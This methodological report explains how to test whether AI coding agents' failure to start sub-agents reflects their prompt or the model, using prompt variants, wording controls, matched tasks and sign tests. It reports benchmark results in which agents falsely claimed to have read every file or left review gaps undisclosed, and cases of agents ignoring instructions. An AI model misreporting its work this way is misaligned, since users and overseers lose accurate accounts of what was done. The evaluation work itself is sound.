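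Disposition of the model = the mean, over neutral harness texts *s* and neutral requests *u*, of Pr(a run contains at least one delegation | *s*, *u*)

If the software's standard instructions forbid delegation unless the user asks, runs under them can measure the product's tendency to delegate but not the model's own. Opus 5 in Claude Code showed no tendency to delegate on OverclaimBench's tasks, but the model's own tendency on those tasks hasn't been measured.

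There is a good case for testing the product as shipped. Most people who use Claude Code or Codex never replace the standard prompt, and OverclaimBench used each company's own harness for that reason. Vendors also adjust these defaults deliberately. GitHub made its Copilot CLI agent more selective about delegation, and in a test on live traffic the change reduced tool failures per session by 23 percent. An evaluator who removes such a default may be testing a combination that hardly anyone uses. Anthropic recommends some delegation instruction for Opus 5 in every harness, so running the model without one departs from that advice.

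The case for testing the model is that the default can change while the model stays the same. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting, from high to medium. It reversed the change on April 7. The lower default affected users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but not developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API. A delegation rate measured in Claude Code could become outdated just as quickly, and it would not apply to developers who supply their own harness. It is also a poor basis for comparing models that receive different instructions, as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 may have.

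For a claim about what customers will see, testing the product with the vendor's instructions is appropriate, and a result of zero delegation needs no correction. A claim about the model alone needs runs under other instructions. So do most safety claims, because attackers can replace the vendor's instructions. Anthropic already tests both ways for some safety questions. Its evaluations of Opus 5 compared the model on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, to the same model reached directly and without a system prompt. The model handled harmful requests better with the instructions, an improvement that would have seemed to come from the model itself if Anthropic had tested only claude.ai.

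A similar pair of tests for delegation is harder to set up. Replacing Claude Code's standard system prompt removes the delegation instruction along with everything else in the prompt, any of which might affect how the agent works. Keeping the prompt and adding a sentence to the user's request changes less, but the sentence has to overcome the instruction. Permission to delegate may not be enough, as with the two agents in *Singularity-Bench*. Mercer warns that a project rule such as "delegate when useful" leaves the model to decide whether the user has requested a sub-agent, and suggests writing "I am requesting the Agent tool for these cases" instead.

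## Choosing the prompt change to test

Once evaluators know which instructions the agent received, they change one and run the tasks again. Different changes test different explanations for a count of zero sub-agents. Deleting a ban on sub-agents tests whether the ban prevented delegation, while ordering the agent to delegate tests whether it can.

### Seven changes, from mildest to strongest

The table orders seven changes by how strongly they push the agent toward delegation. The sample wordings are for a task of reviewing many folders of files.

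| Change | Sample wording | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a prohibition | Delete "Do not use sub-agents unless the user asks." | An instruction prevented delegation |
| State that the tool exists | "The Agent tool starts a sub-agent." | The model overlooked the tool |
| Permit its use | "You may use sub-agents for this task." | The model treated delegation as off limits |
| Hint when it helps | "Sub-agents are useful for reviewing separate folders." | The model didn't see that the task suited delegation |
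| Encourage it with reasons | "Consider giving each folder to a sub-agent, which keeps your own context free for comparing results." | The model saw too little benefit in delegating |
| Show an example | A complete spawn call and brief for some other task | The model didn't know how to delegate |
| Require it | "Give at least one folder to a sub-agent." | The model or the setup cannot delegate |

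If the agent starts delegating after the evaluator deletes a ban on delegation and changes nothing else, the ban in the prompt caused the original count of zero. Deleting a ban gives clearer evidence than any other change on the list because it adds no mention of sub-agents to the prompt. If the count stays at zero, the ban may still have been one of several obstacles. For example, another instruction might repeat it, or the model might not delegate on these tasks anyway.

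Telling the agent in its prompt that the sub-agent tool exists usually adds little, because the harness already describes the tool. It matters more when the harness withholds a tool's full definition until the agent searches for it. If the agent starts delegating after this change, that suggests the model had missed the tool. If it still never delegates, that explanation is unlikely.

If the model delegates once the prompt permits it, it had probably been treating the prompt's silence, or a rule such as "only when asked", as a ban. If it still doesn't delegate, it may have understood that it was allowed to and seen no reason to, or it may not have counted permission as a request. When permission didn't lead to delegation, *Singularity-Bench* next required at least five sub-agent tasks, without testing any wording between the two.

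A hint describes when delegation is useful but leaves the model to decide whether the current task qualifies. If the model then delegates, the original prompt's lack of this guidance was a large part of the problem. If it doesn't, it may have judged the task unsuitable, or it may need a stronger instruction.

*SearchSwarm* uses a system prompt that strongly encourages delegation. It warns the main agent that its attention is limited, tells it "do NOT do everything yourself", and recommends sending out several sub-agents early in an investigation. The researchers tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 difficult web-search questions. It scored 47.7 without a spawn tool, 50.0 with the tool and only a description of its parameters, and 57.7 with the full harness, under which it also delegated much more often. But another model, Tongyi DeepResearch, never delegated in the same harness until the researchers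 trained it to. Mild wording can't explain this, but without a condition that required sub-agents, it's unclear whether the model was unable to delegate or just not inclined to.

Adding an example to the prompt helps if the agent doesn't know how to call a sub-agent. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with simpler tools in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. When they told two Llama models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the models described calling one but never produced a valid call. The larger model's accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 percent. More encouragement probably wouldn't fix that, but a sample call might. The example should come from a different task than the one being tested, because otherwise the model could copy it without deciding anything.

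If the agent delegates when the prompt requires it, delegation was possible. If it doesn't, the evaluator should first check the tool, the permissions and the logs, but the agent may also have ignored the instruction. Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, instructed Claude Code to call a tool that maps the connections between files before it edited anything. The agent ignored the instruction in 51 of 88 runs, although it could use the tool and did so in the other 37.

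The order of the list is only a rough guide to how much each wording will change the agent's behavior. Sun and colleagues gave six open-weight models five prompts, ranging from "tool use is mandatory" to "do not use any tools". Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" produced almost the same behavior as giving no instruction about tool use. Those models already called tools about once or twice per task, often without needing to, so the result may not apply to agents that never delegate. But it shows that two wordings can look different to an evaluator and have nearly the same effect.

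### Compliance, ability and disposition

Prompts that require delegation, like those in OverclaimBench's companion experiment, test whether the agent follows the instruction and whether it can start a sub-agent, but not whether it tends to delegate when the prompt doesn't require it.

Such prompts also measure only part of an agent's ability. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) studied agents that can operate a computer either by clicking on the screen or by calling tools. Adding tool documentation to the prompt tripled the calls it was meant to encourage, and rewarding tool use in training raised the share of spreadsheet tasks with tool calls from 3 to 33 percent. Neither change made the agents more accurate. Nearly all of the trained model's calls ran without an error, but none of its 23 attempts at one kind of find-and-replace did what the task needed. Similarly, an agent told to delegate could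 start a sub-agent, give it useless instructions and do the work itself, and the run would still count as delegated.

Ordering an agent to use a tool can also change how it approaches the rest of the task. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), agents faced temptations to abandon a goal, and the prompt either allowed or required them to use a tool for questioning themselves first. Requiring the tool raised the odds of failure by about 10 percent and shifted the reasons agents gave for failing from impulse toward weighing costs and benefits. Runs with required sub-agents may therefore differ from unprompted runs in more than the number of sub-agents.

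The line between a neutral prompt and a request to delegate is partly a matter of judgment. Permission and hints leave the choice to the agent, while strong encouragement like *SearchSwarm*'s is close to a request. An evaluator can decide in advance which wordings count as neutral and report the delegation rate for each wording separately. If delegation first appears under strong encouragement, this shows that prompts can raise the rate, but it is weaker evidence that the original prompt was keeping the agent from delegating.

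### The same permission, different models

In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of permission on 13 models. They gave agents industrial data to analyze in stages, where a failed check at one stage can make the later analyses invalid. A good analyst would stop or change course after such a failure. The standard instructions didn't mention that stopping early could count as finishing the job, so the researchers also ran the tasks with an added paragraph that began "stopping is a complete answer".

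In one case, factory inspectors accept or reject circuit boards by eye. A first study finds their judgments unreliable. The factory rewrites the criteria, but a second study finds them still unreliable. The reject counts can't be trusted, so the analysis should end there. Under the standard instructions, all 13 agents calculated the failing result correctly and then analyzed the reject counts anyway.

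Two of the 13 agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, stopped when given permission to. Claude Opus 5 cut its extra analyses from eight to one, and the other agents' behavior changed little. The detailed results list outcomes under permission for only 11 agents, omitting both Qwen models, so the fair count may be two of 11. Each agent had only one scored run per condition in this comparison.

The effect of permission also varied by model across the full set of 97 tasks. At points where the agent should have stopped or changed course, permission raised Astra's accuracy from 23 to 79 percent and Fable 5.1's from 17 to 44 percent, but left DeepSeek V4 Pro's at 23 percent. It also lowered Astra's accuracy at points where it should have continued, from 82 to 67 percent.

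Peng and colleagues ran a preregistered follow-up with Astra, the model that had changed most, and DeepSeek, which had changed least. A paraphrase of the permission had nearly the same effect on Astra as the original. DeepSeek still stopped correctly only 19 percent of the time with the original permission and 28 percent with the paraphrase. But when the prompt stated the rules for when an analysis is valid, without mentioning completion, DeepSeek stopped correctly 44 percent of the time, 25 points above its rate under the standard instructions. The same rules helped Astra much less and lowered its accuracy by 42 points in cases where it should have continued.

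If a mild prompt doesn't get an agent to delegate, a stronger or different one still might. An evaluator who had tried only permission on DeepSeek would have wrongly concluded that wording made no difference. Each model also needs its own test. If permission gets one model to use sub-agents but not another, the second model's failure could still come from its prompt. Stopping early and starting sub-agents are different behaviors, so the size of these effects won't carry over, but in both cases a prompt allows something that the agent doesn't do by default.

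### How much prompts and scaffolds can change

A case study from June 2026 shows how far an agent's usual performance can fall below what it can do. Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a prompt that would make a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write poems that a hidden judge would score highly. The agent could learn the judge's preferences only by submitting poems for scoring, and it could get only a fixed number of scores. The researchers varied the prompt and the scaffold (here, the harness and the way it responds to the agent), and tested each condition with several judges and several repetitions.

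The best combination roughly doubled the final score at every budget. It had two parts:

- The added prompt told the agent that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible, and gave general advice on searching for better solutions. The statement about learnability seems to have mattered most. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 scores, that statement alone raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalized scale.
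- The scaffold change was a handoff. Whenever the agent submitted its answer, the harness replaced it with a fresh agent, which received a summary and the earlier results. Shortening the agent's context at regular intervals also worked well.

With the added prompt, agents made better use of their scoring budget but didn't use more of it. They also used about 1.3 times as many tokens for thinking.

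Attempts to force more effort went less well. One scaffold withheld the final evaluation until the agent had spent 95 percent of its budget, so agents scored very large batches of poems late in the run just to use it up. Another told the agent to work harder each time it tried to finish. In 13 of those 15 runs, the agent eventually replied that it had no improvements left to make, with more than half the budget unspent on average. A long instruction to try hard didn't help, and neither did a manager agent that divided the budget among sub-agents.

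These experiments measured scores, not delegation, and the handoffs don't count as delegation because the harness started each new agent. The statement about learnability also gave the agent new information about the task, so it changed more than the wording. Still, the results make it risky to treat a model's behavior under one prompt as its limit. They also suggest that explaining to an agent why sub-agents would help may work better than urging it to use them, and that an agent forced to meet a quota may do so wastefully.

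### Controls on the wording

A prompt change can affect delegation for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The basic control is to change one instruction at a time. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested a condition that both made sub-agents available and encouraged their use. This showed that the combination didn't significantly improve scores on machine-learning tasks. But if the same condition were used to test delegation, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the tool or the encouragement had caused a change.

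Paipuru's results have a similar problem. The agent never used the mapping tool in 30 runs on one group of tasks. After Paipuru moved the instruction into a checklist at the end of the prompt, the agent used the tool in all 31 runs on another group. Paipuru attributes much of the increase to the new format, but the second group also contained the tasks where an ordinary keyword search was least useful, so the difference in tasks may explain some or all of it.

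When two things have changed together, the remedy is to test the missing combination. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* for a test of whether models abandon their answers when a user objects. In the original test, objections were more effective before the model answered than after. But in its milder versions, only the early objections named a specific alternative answer. When Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also named one, the late objections were more effective in three of the five pairings of model and task format they tested.

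The position of an instruction matters as well as its wording. Gupta and colleagues moved a sentence about answer format, unchanged, from the objection to the question. Llama 3.1 8B then gave in to the objection 5.1 percentage points less often, while Qwen3 4B showed no meaningful change. The sentence permitting delegation should therefore stay in the same place in every run, either in the system prompt or in the user's request.

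Another control is an irrelevant instruction of equal length, because adding any sentence might change what an agent does. Gupta and colleagues used "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening", which is within one token of the length of one of their real instructions. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why this control is useful. It compared a reminder not to see patterns that aren't there with a generic reminder of similar length. Both changed the model's internal activity related to instructions and structure, but only the reminder about patterns substantially increased activity related to analysis and causal reasoning.

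For a delegation test, "You may use British or American spelling" is a good match for "You may use sub-agents for this task" because both are permissions of about the same length. If agents start delegating as often after the spelling sentence as after the sub-agent sentence, the permission to use sub-agents wasn't what changed their behavior. When the change is to delete a ban on sub-agents, the evaluator can replace the ban with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

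The evaluator also needs several paraphrases of each change, because wording alone can affect the results. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) used 12 versions of a pressuring text to measure how readily small models' answers to factual questions collapse under pressure. For one model, the results of individual versions ranged from 22.2 points below the standard text's result to 8.3 points above it. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small models personality questionnaires while varying both the assigned persona and the wording of the prompt. For a substantial share of the questions, changes that should have made no difference accounted for more of the variation than the personas did.

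Suppose one version of a permission leads to delegation in 40 percent of runs and four paraphrases of it never do. The evaluator has found a sentence that works, but hasn't shown that permission works in general. A fair comparison would set the average delegation rate for all the permissions against the average for all the hints, and report the spread within each group. If the paraphrases within a group differ as much as the groups do, the experiment can't show whether permissions or hints work better.

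A prohibition condition tests the other extreme with a sentence such as "Do not use sub-agents for this task". If the detector still reports sub-agents, then the agent is ignoring instructions about them, the harness is starting some itself, or the detector is giving false alarms. Any of these would cast doubt on the other conditions. If the original prompt also produces no delegation, the prohibition can't lower the count, but comparing the two conditions can still show whether their runs are similar in other ways, such as how many files the agent reads itself.

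Finally, the evaluator should settle on the wording before seeing any results. For *Knowledge After Collapse*, two people wrote six versions each and froze them before any model had responded. Having two writers also guarded against one person's habits. An evaluator who keeps revising the wording after seeing results might stop when an agent delegates and report only the version that seemed to work. If the agent delegates in 5 percent of runs regardless of the hint, trying ten useless wordings once each gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, chance of at least one apparent success. The evaluator can still test wordings on practice tasks, as long as those runs stay out of the final count.

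### When the prompt reveals what the evaluator wants

Most of the changes on the list mention sub-agents, and the mention alone may influence the agent. *The Ethics Engine* (2025) compares models' sensitivity to wording with demand characteristics, the psychological term for cues in an experiment that let participants guess what the researcher expects. Participants may then behave as expected, and a model trained to be helpful may do something similar when a prompt otherwise about reviewing files mentions sub-agents for no obvious reason.

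Gupta and colleagues' results show how strong such a cue can be. When an objection named a particular answer, models adopted that answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often than when it didn't. In the simplest version, the objection gave no reason to prefer that answer. "You may use sub-agents" also names a particular option, so any rise in delegation could come from the permission, the apparent request, or both.

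The paragraph about stopping in *DMAIC-Bench* gave agents permission to stop, but it also told them that stopping at a failed check would be "scored as complete and correct" and that continuing would earn nothing. An agent that stopped might have been responding to the permission or to the scoring. A delegation test should not mention scores unless the evaluator wants to know how agents respond to incentives.

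The evaluator can make the mention less suggestive by naming both options, as in "You may work alone or use sub-agents", or by listing sub-agents among the agent's other tools. Comparing these versions with plain permission roughly measures how much the emphasis matters. If the agent delegates only when the prompt singles out sub-agents, it may be doing what it thinks the user wants. That can be good behavior in a product, but it is closer to compliance than to a disposition to delegate.

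## Matching tasks and runs across conditions

If an agent starts using sub-agents after a prompt change, the cause may be the new wording, but it may also be larger tasks or newer software. Evaluators can rule out such alternatives by running the same tasks under both prompts and keeping everything else the same. They often can't afford to rerun the whole benchmark, so they choose a matched subset, a selection of the original tasks to run under every condition.

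### Choosing the tasks

Ndzomga (2026) reports in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that running one agent once on 50 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163. Testing four prompts with five runs per task would cost 20 times as much, or $3,260.

A well-chosen subset of tasks can be much cheaper to run than the full set and nearly as informative. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) used 100 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks to estimate the success rate of GPT 5.2 Codex. This cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points. The method groups tasks by features known in advance, such as task type, source program and description length, then takes one task from each group in turn until the budget runs out.

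That accuracy figure applies to success rates, and delegation rates may be harder to estimate. But including tasks of many types, sizes and difficulties is just as useful when counting sub-agents, because an agent may delegate on only one kind of task, as Grok 4.6 did with OverclaimBench's proof review.

The subset should also include tasks that divide into independent pieces, such as reviews of many unrelated files, so that the agent has a reason to delegate.

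How many divisible tasks to include depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 200 tasks are divisible, and the evaluator can run only 20 tasks, once each. If an agent under the new prompt would delegate in half of its runs on divisible tasks and never on the others, its delegation rate across the whole benchmark would be 10 percent.

- A random subset would contain about four divisible tasks and produce about two runs with delegation. It gives an unbiased estimate of the benchmark-wide rate, meaning that the errors average out to zero over many such samples. But there is about a 12 percent chance that no run would contain a sub-agent, which would make the prompt look useless.
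- A subset of 20 divisible tasks would produce about ten runs with delegation and almost certainly at least one. It gives the prompt its best chance to work, but its 50 percent rate is five times the rate for the benchmark.

Asgari and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when looking for tasks an agent would fail. They had a language model judge each task's difficulty and picked the hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, 53.0 percent of the tasks chosen this way revealed failures, compared to 27.4 percent of randomly chosen tasks. Picking the hardest tasks is better for finding failures to study, but would badly overstate how often the agent fails.

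An evaluator who wants both can sample the two groups separately and weight each group's result by its share of the benchmark. In the example, the evaluator would multiply the rate on divisible tasks by 0.2 and the rate on the others by 0.8, then add the two.

Results from other models can also help in choosing tasks. To rank agents, Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts solved, since a task that every agent solves can't separate good agents from bad ones. This removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks and mostly preserved the rankings. A delegation test would similarly keep tasks on which other models delegate in some runs but not all. Like the divisible tasks, these are better for comparing prompts than for estimating a benchmark-wide rate.

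The evaluator should settle the rule for choosing tasks, like the wording of the prompts, before seeing any results. In a strict version of this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) published its datasets, 11 configurations and rules for excluding results on March 25, 2026, before the models it would test had come out. A plan for a delegation test should also give the number of runs per task, the definition of a delegation and what to do with runs that crash.

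### More tasks or more runs

Agents can behave differently each time they attempt the same task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations that varied the information, reasoning, instructions, time and model. About 54 percent of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

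Repeated runs reduce this noise, but they can't make up for a small number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows why. For *n* randomly chosen tasks with *K* runs each:

Variance of the average = (*B* + *W* / *K*) / *n*

Here *B* is how much the true rate varies from task to task, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

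In one of Miller's examples, the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. If delegation rates varied in the same way, an evaluator with a budget of 100 runs would get a standard error of 13.5 percentage points from 5 tasks with 20 runs each, 5.8 points from 50 tasks with 2 runs each, and 5.0 points from 100 tasks with 1 run each. OverclaimBench used 5 tasks with 20 runs each, which gives good estimates for those tasks but only a rough estimate for file reviews in general.

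Tasks that resemble each other also add less information. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) calculated that 40 programming tasks from two randomly chosen software projects were worth only about 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. The loss was far greater for math problems that were variants of the same templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 with 100 problems from 10 templates. An agent asked to review the same program in ten different tasks may make the same decision about delegation each time.

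### What to hold fixed

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers specify the exact model version, settings, token and time limits, and date of access before collecting data. Everything in the following list should be the same under both prompts, because any difference could affect delegation or how it is recorded.

- The model snapshot and the company that serves it. In OverclaimBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61 percent of the planted defects when Baidu served the model and 42 percent when Novita did.
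- The harness version and its instructions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added on April 16, 2026, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic removed it on April 20. An evaluator who ran the original prompt on April 15 and the new one on April 17 would have tested both changes at once.
- The tools. Wiedmann and colleagues found that asking agents to verify their answers barely changed whether they did so, while a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. A new tool could easily have a larger effect than the wording.
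- The budget of time, tokens and steps. An agent with five minutes may have more reason to split up the work than an agent with an hour.
- The reasoning effort and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this can change the behavior under study.
- The environment, including memory limits. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model and harness scored 6 percentage points higher on the same tasks when its containers had no resource limits than under strict ones. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 0.5 percent. Sub-agents that run several programs at once may need more memory, so a tight limit could end more of the runs that delegate.
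- The detector and any AI grader. OverclaimBench had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether reports of incomplete reviews were misleading. The researchers repeated each of the 774 judgments until they had eight, and found that a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time. A different grader might have drawn the line elsewhere.

The prompts should also differ in only one instruction. When *Singularity-Bench* moved from permitting sub-agents to requiring them, it also added a rule that only one GPU-heavy benchmark could run at a time, so either change could have affected the results.

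### Rerunning the original prompt

The zero from the original evaluation isn't a good baseline, even if the evaluator has recorded all these settings, because vendors can change things that outside evaluators don't see. In spring 2026, three changes, including the lower default reasoning effort in March, made Claude Code worse for different groups of users at different times. Anthropic writes that its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. An evaluator who compared new runs to older ones during those weeks could have attributed the effect of one of these changes to a prompt.

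The other reason for rerunning the original prompt is that the agent may have worked alone the first time by chance. Suppose an agent delegates in 10 percent of its runs on every task. An evaluator runs each task once, picks 20 tasks on which the agent worked alone, and runs them again with a new prompt that has no effect. About two of the new runs will contain a sub-agent, and the prompt will seem to have worked. Rerunning the original prompt on those 20 tasks would also have produced about two runs with a sub-agent.

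It is best to mix the runs of the two prompts, for example by running each task under both prompts in random order on the same day. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it hasn't measured the effect. It recommends spreading runs over several times and days, but this wouldn't help much if all the runs of one prompt took place at night.

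An evaluator can also check the analysis by comparing two batches of extra runs under the original prompt. There is no true difference between such batches, so an analysis that often finds a difference in delegation between them can't be trusted to detect the effect of a new prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

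### Comparing each task with itself

In a paired analysis, the evaluator calculates the share of runs in which the agent delegates under each prompt, then subtracts one share from the other for each task. Miller recommends this because some tasks get higher scores than others under any condition, and subtracting removes much of that variation. In an example where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

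The gain in precision from pairing disappears when one prompt never leads to delegation, because that prompt's results are all zeros and can't correlate with the other's. Pairing still ensures that neither prompt gets more divisible tasks than the other. It is more useful when both prompts produce some delegation, as might happen when one permits delegation and the other hints at it.

A simple way to test the result is the sign test. The evaluator sets aside the tasks whose rate didn't change and counts how many of the others went up and how many went down. If the prompt had no effect, each of these tasks would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that all *m* of them would go in the same direction is:

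*p* = 2 × (1/2)ᵐ

The 2 makes the test two-sided, so it allows for a change in either direction. If six tasks go from no delegation to some and none go back, *p* = 0.031, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. With five tasks, *p* = 0.0625, which is above it. If one task goes the other way, it takes eight increases to get below the threshold (*p* = 0.039), because seven give *p* = 0.070.

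The sign test counts each task once, however many runs it had. If 20 runs on one task all contain sub-agents and no other task changes, *m* is 1 and *p* is 1. Counting tasks rather than runs avoids a mistake Miller warns about, which is calculating a standard error as if repeated answers to one question were independent. The sign test is also exact, so it works with small numbers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formulas tend to make error bars much too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions.

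Both prompts need the same number of runs per task. If an agent delegates in 10 percent of runs regardless of the prompt, the chance of seeing at least one delegation on a task is 41 percent with five runs and 10 percent with one. An evaluator who ran the new prompt five times per task and the original once would find many tasks where the new prompt appeared to cause delegation.

The evaluator can also use the sign test to decide how many tasks to include. If a new prompt produces some delegation on about half of the tasks, an evaluator with 12 tasks has only a 61 percent chance of seeing the six changes needed. With 16 tasks, the chance is 89 percent. The sign test ignores the size of each change, so a task that goes from 0 to 1 delegating run out of 20 counts the same as a task that goes from 0 to 20. The evaluator should therefore report the delegation rates as well.

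### OverclaimBench's controlled experiment

The companion experiment in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* is a good example of matched conditions. It tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on the benchmark's five file reviews. Each model did each review 20 times with sub-agents required and 20 times with sub-agents prohibited, for 1,200 runs in total. The files were the same in both conditions, and the task prompts differed in only one instruction. One version told the agent to "use subagents to carry out substantive portions of the work" and to combine the findings itself. The other told it not to use sub-agents and to "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself".

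All 1,200 runs followed the instruction they were given, so no statistical test is needed to show that the instruction controlled delegation on these five tasks. A two-sided sign test on five tasks cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so generalizing to other tasks has to rest on how similar they are to these five.

The experiment also measured how thorough the reviews were and whether the agents reported their work honestly. A file counted as touched if a line unique to that file appeared in the output of a tool call by the agent or a sub-agent. A review was incomplete if any file went untouched, and its report was misleading if the agent claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose the gap. Each cell in this table gives the result with sub-agents prohibited, then the result with sub-agents required.

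| Model | Files touched (%) | Planted defects reported (%) | Incomplete reviews | Misleading reports among incomplete reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0 → 93.2 | 27.7 → 53.7 | 74 → 57 | 60.8 → 84.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.5 → 99.7 | 69.7 → 95.7 | 28 → 6 | 75.0 → 83.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.2 → 97.8 | 54.7 → 75.7 | 57 → 22 | 64.9 → 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.3 → 99.2 | 44.7 → 58.7 | 61 → 22 | 95.1 → 90.9 |
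| GPT-5.6 Terra | 84.6 → 95.5 | 41.3 → 51.3 | 75 → 64 | 93.3 → 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.7 → 98.4 | 61.7 → 82.7 | 47 → 24 | 95.7 → 100 |
| All six | 86.9 → 97.3 | 49.9 → 69.6 | 342 → 195 | 80.7 → 93.8 |

For every model, agents that had to delegate touched more files and reported more defects. They also read more of each file, with the share of unique lines read rising from 67.0 to 87.3 percent. Because the researchers decided which runs would delegate, the differences can't come from agents choosing to delegate on easier tasks.

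However, the prohibition itself may have had an effect. Opus 5 and the three GPT models never delegated in OverclaimBench's main runs, where the prompt was neutral, and touched every file in 120 of 400 runs. When the prompt prohibited sub-agents, they again never delegated but touched every file in 189 of 400. For Opus 5 alone, the number rose from 39 to 72 out of 100. Being told to do all the work themselves may have made the agents more thorough, or something else may have differed between the two sets of runs. Running a neutral condition alongside the other two would have helped separate these explanations. It would also have shown how much requiring sub-agents improves on the original prompt, which may be more than the table suggests.

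### Why the share of misleading reports rose

When agents had to delegate, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 of 600 runs. As a share of incomplete reviews, shown in the last column of the table, misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent because the number of incomplete reviews fell by a larger proportion. The higher percentage therefore isn't evidence that delegation makes agents less honest. Sonnet 5 was the only model with more misleading reports when it had to delegate, and its total rose only from 45 to 48.

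The two percentages describe different groups of reviews. Delegation helped agents complete many reviews that would otherwise have been incomplete, and those still incomplete may have been unusual. For example, suppose that 80 of 100 reviews are incomplete without sub-agents, and that 60 of the reports on them are misleading while 20 admit the gap. If sub-agents complete 20 of the reviews with misleading reports and 15 of those with admissions, 40 misleading reports and 5 admissions remain. The misleading share rises from 75 to 89 percent, although no agent has become less honest.

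Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, because the researchers sort the runs by something the treatment affects. Here the treatment is the instruction about sub-agents, and the variable is whether the review was complete. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that such a comparison generally has no causal interpretation. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that social scientists often distort their results this way without realizing it.

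An evaluator could easily make the same mistake in a delegation test by excluding short runs because they seem too simple to need sub-agents. A prompt that encourages delegation can change how long a run lasts, so it is safer to exclude tasks based only on what was known before the runs began.

The rise could still reflect a real change in how agents report their work. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review fell from 207 to 98, but runs that left a gap undisclosed without claiming a complete review rose from 69 to 85. A main agent that hasn't read the files itself might be less aware of what its sub-agents missed. The experiment can't separate such an effect from the change in which reviews were incomplete.

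### Agents that chose to delegate

In OverclaimBench's main runs, by contrast, delegation appears to make agents more honest. With neutral prompts, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 delegated in some runs but not others. Among incomplete reviews, agents falsely claimed to have read everything in 24 of 43 runs with sub-agents (56 percent) and 63 of 85 without them (74 percent).

Part of the contradiction comes from using different measures. The 56 and 74 percent figures include only explicit false claims, while the 80.7 and 93.8 percent figures from the controlled experiment also include undisclosed gaps and cover six models. The apparent benefit of delegation disappears when only explicit false claims by Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 are counted in the controlled experiment. These claims occurred in 82 of 131 incomplete reviews without sub-agents (63 percent) and 52 of 79 with them (66 percent).

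Self-selection also affects the main runs, because the agents decided when to delegate. The researchers note that these decisions varied by task and that the comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of delegation. Agents might have delegated more on tasks where false claims were already less common, or agents that planned carefully might have been more likely both to delegate and to report accurately.

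Counting all runs instead of only incomplete reviews avoids the post-treatment problem but not self-selection. In the main runs, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 made false claims in 23 percent of runs with sub-agents and 66 percent of runs without them, a difference of 43 percentage points. When the researchers decided which runs would delegate, the rates were 26 and 41 percent, a difference of 15 points. Some of that gap could come from the prohibition's effect on the runs without sub-agents, but an evaluator with only the main runs could have overestimated the benefit of delegation by a factor of almost three.

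## What a count of zero shows

Claude Opus 5 started no sub-agents in its 100 neutral runs of OverclaimBench. An agent that delegates in 1 percent of its runs would produce the same result 37 percent of the time. So a zero count can't show that an agent never delegates, but it makes high rates implausible. The highest plausible rate depends on the number of runs, how similar they are and how reliable the detector is.

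### The upper limit

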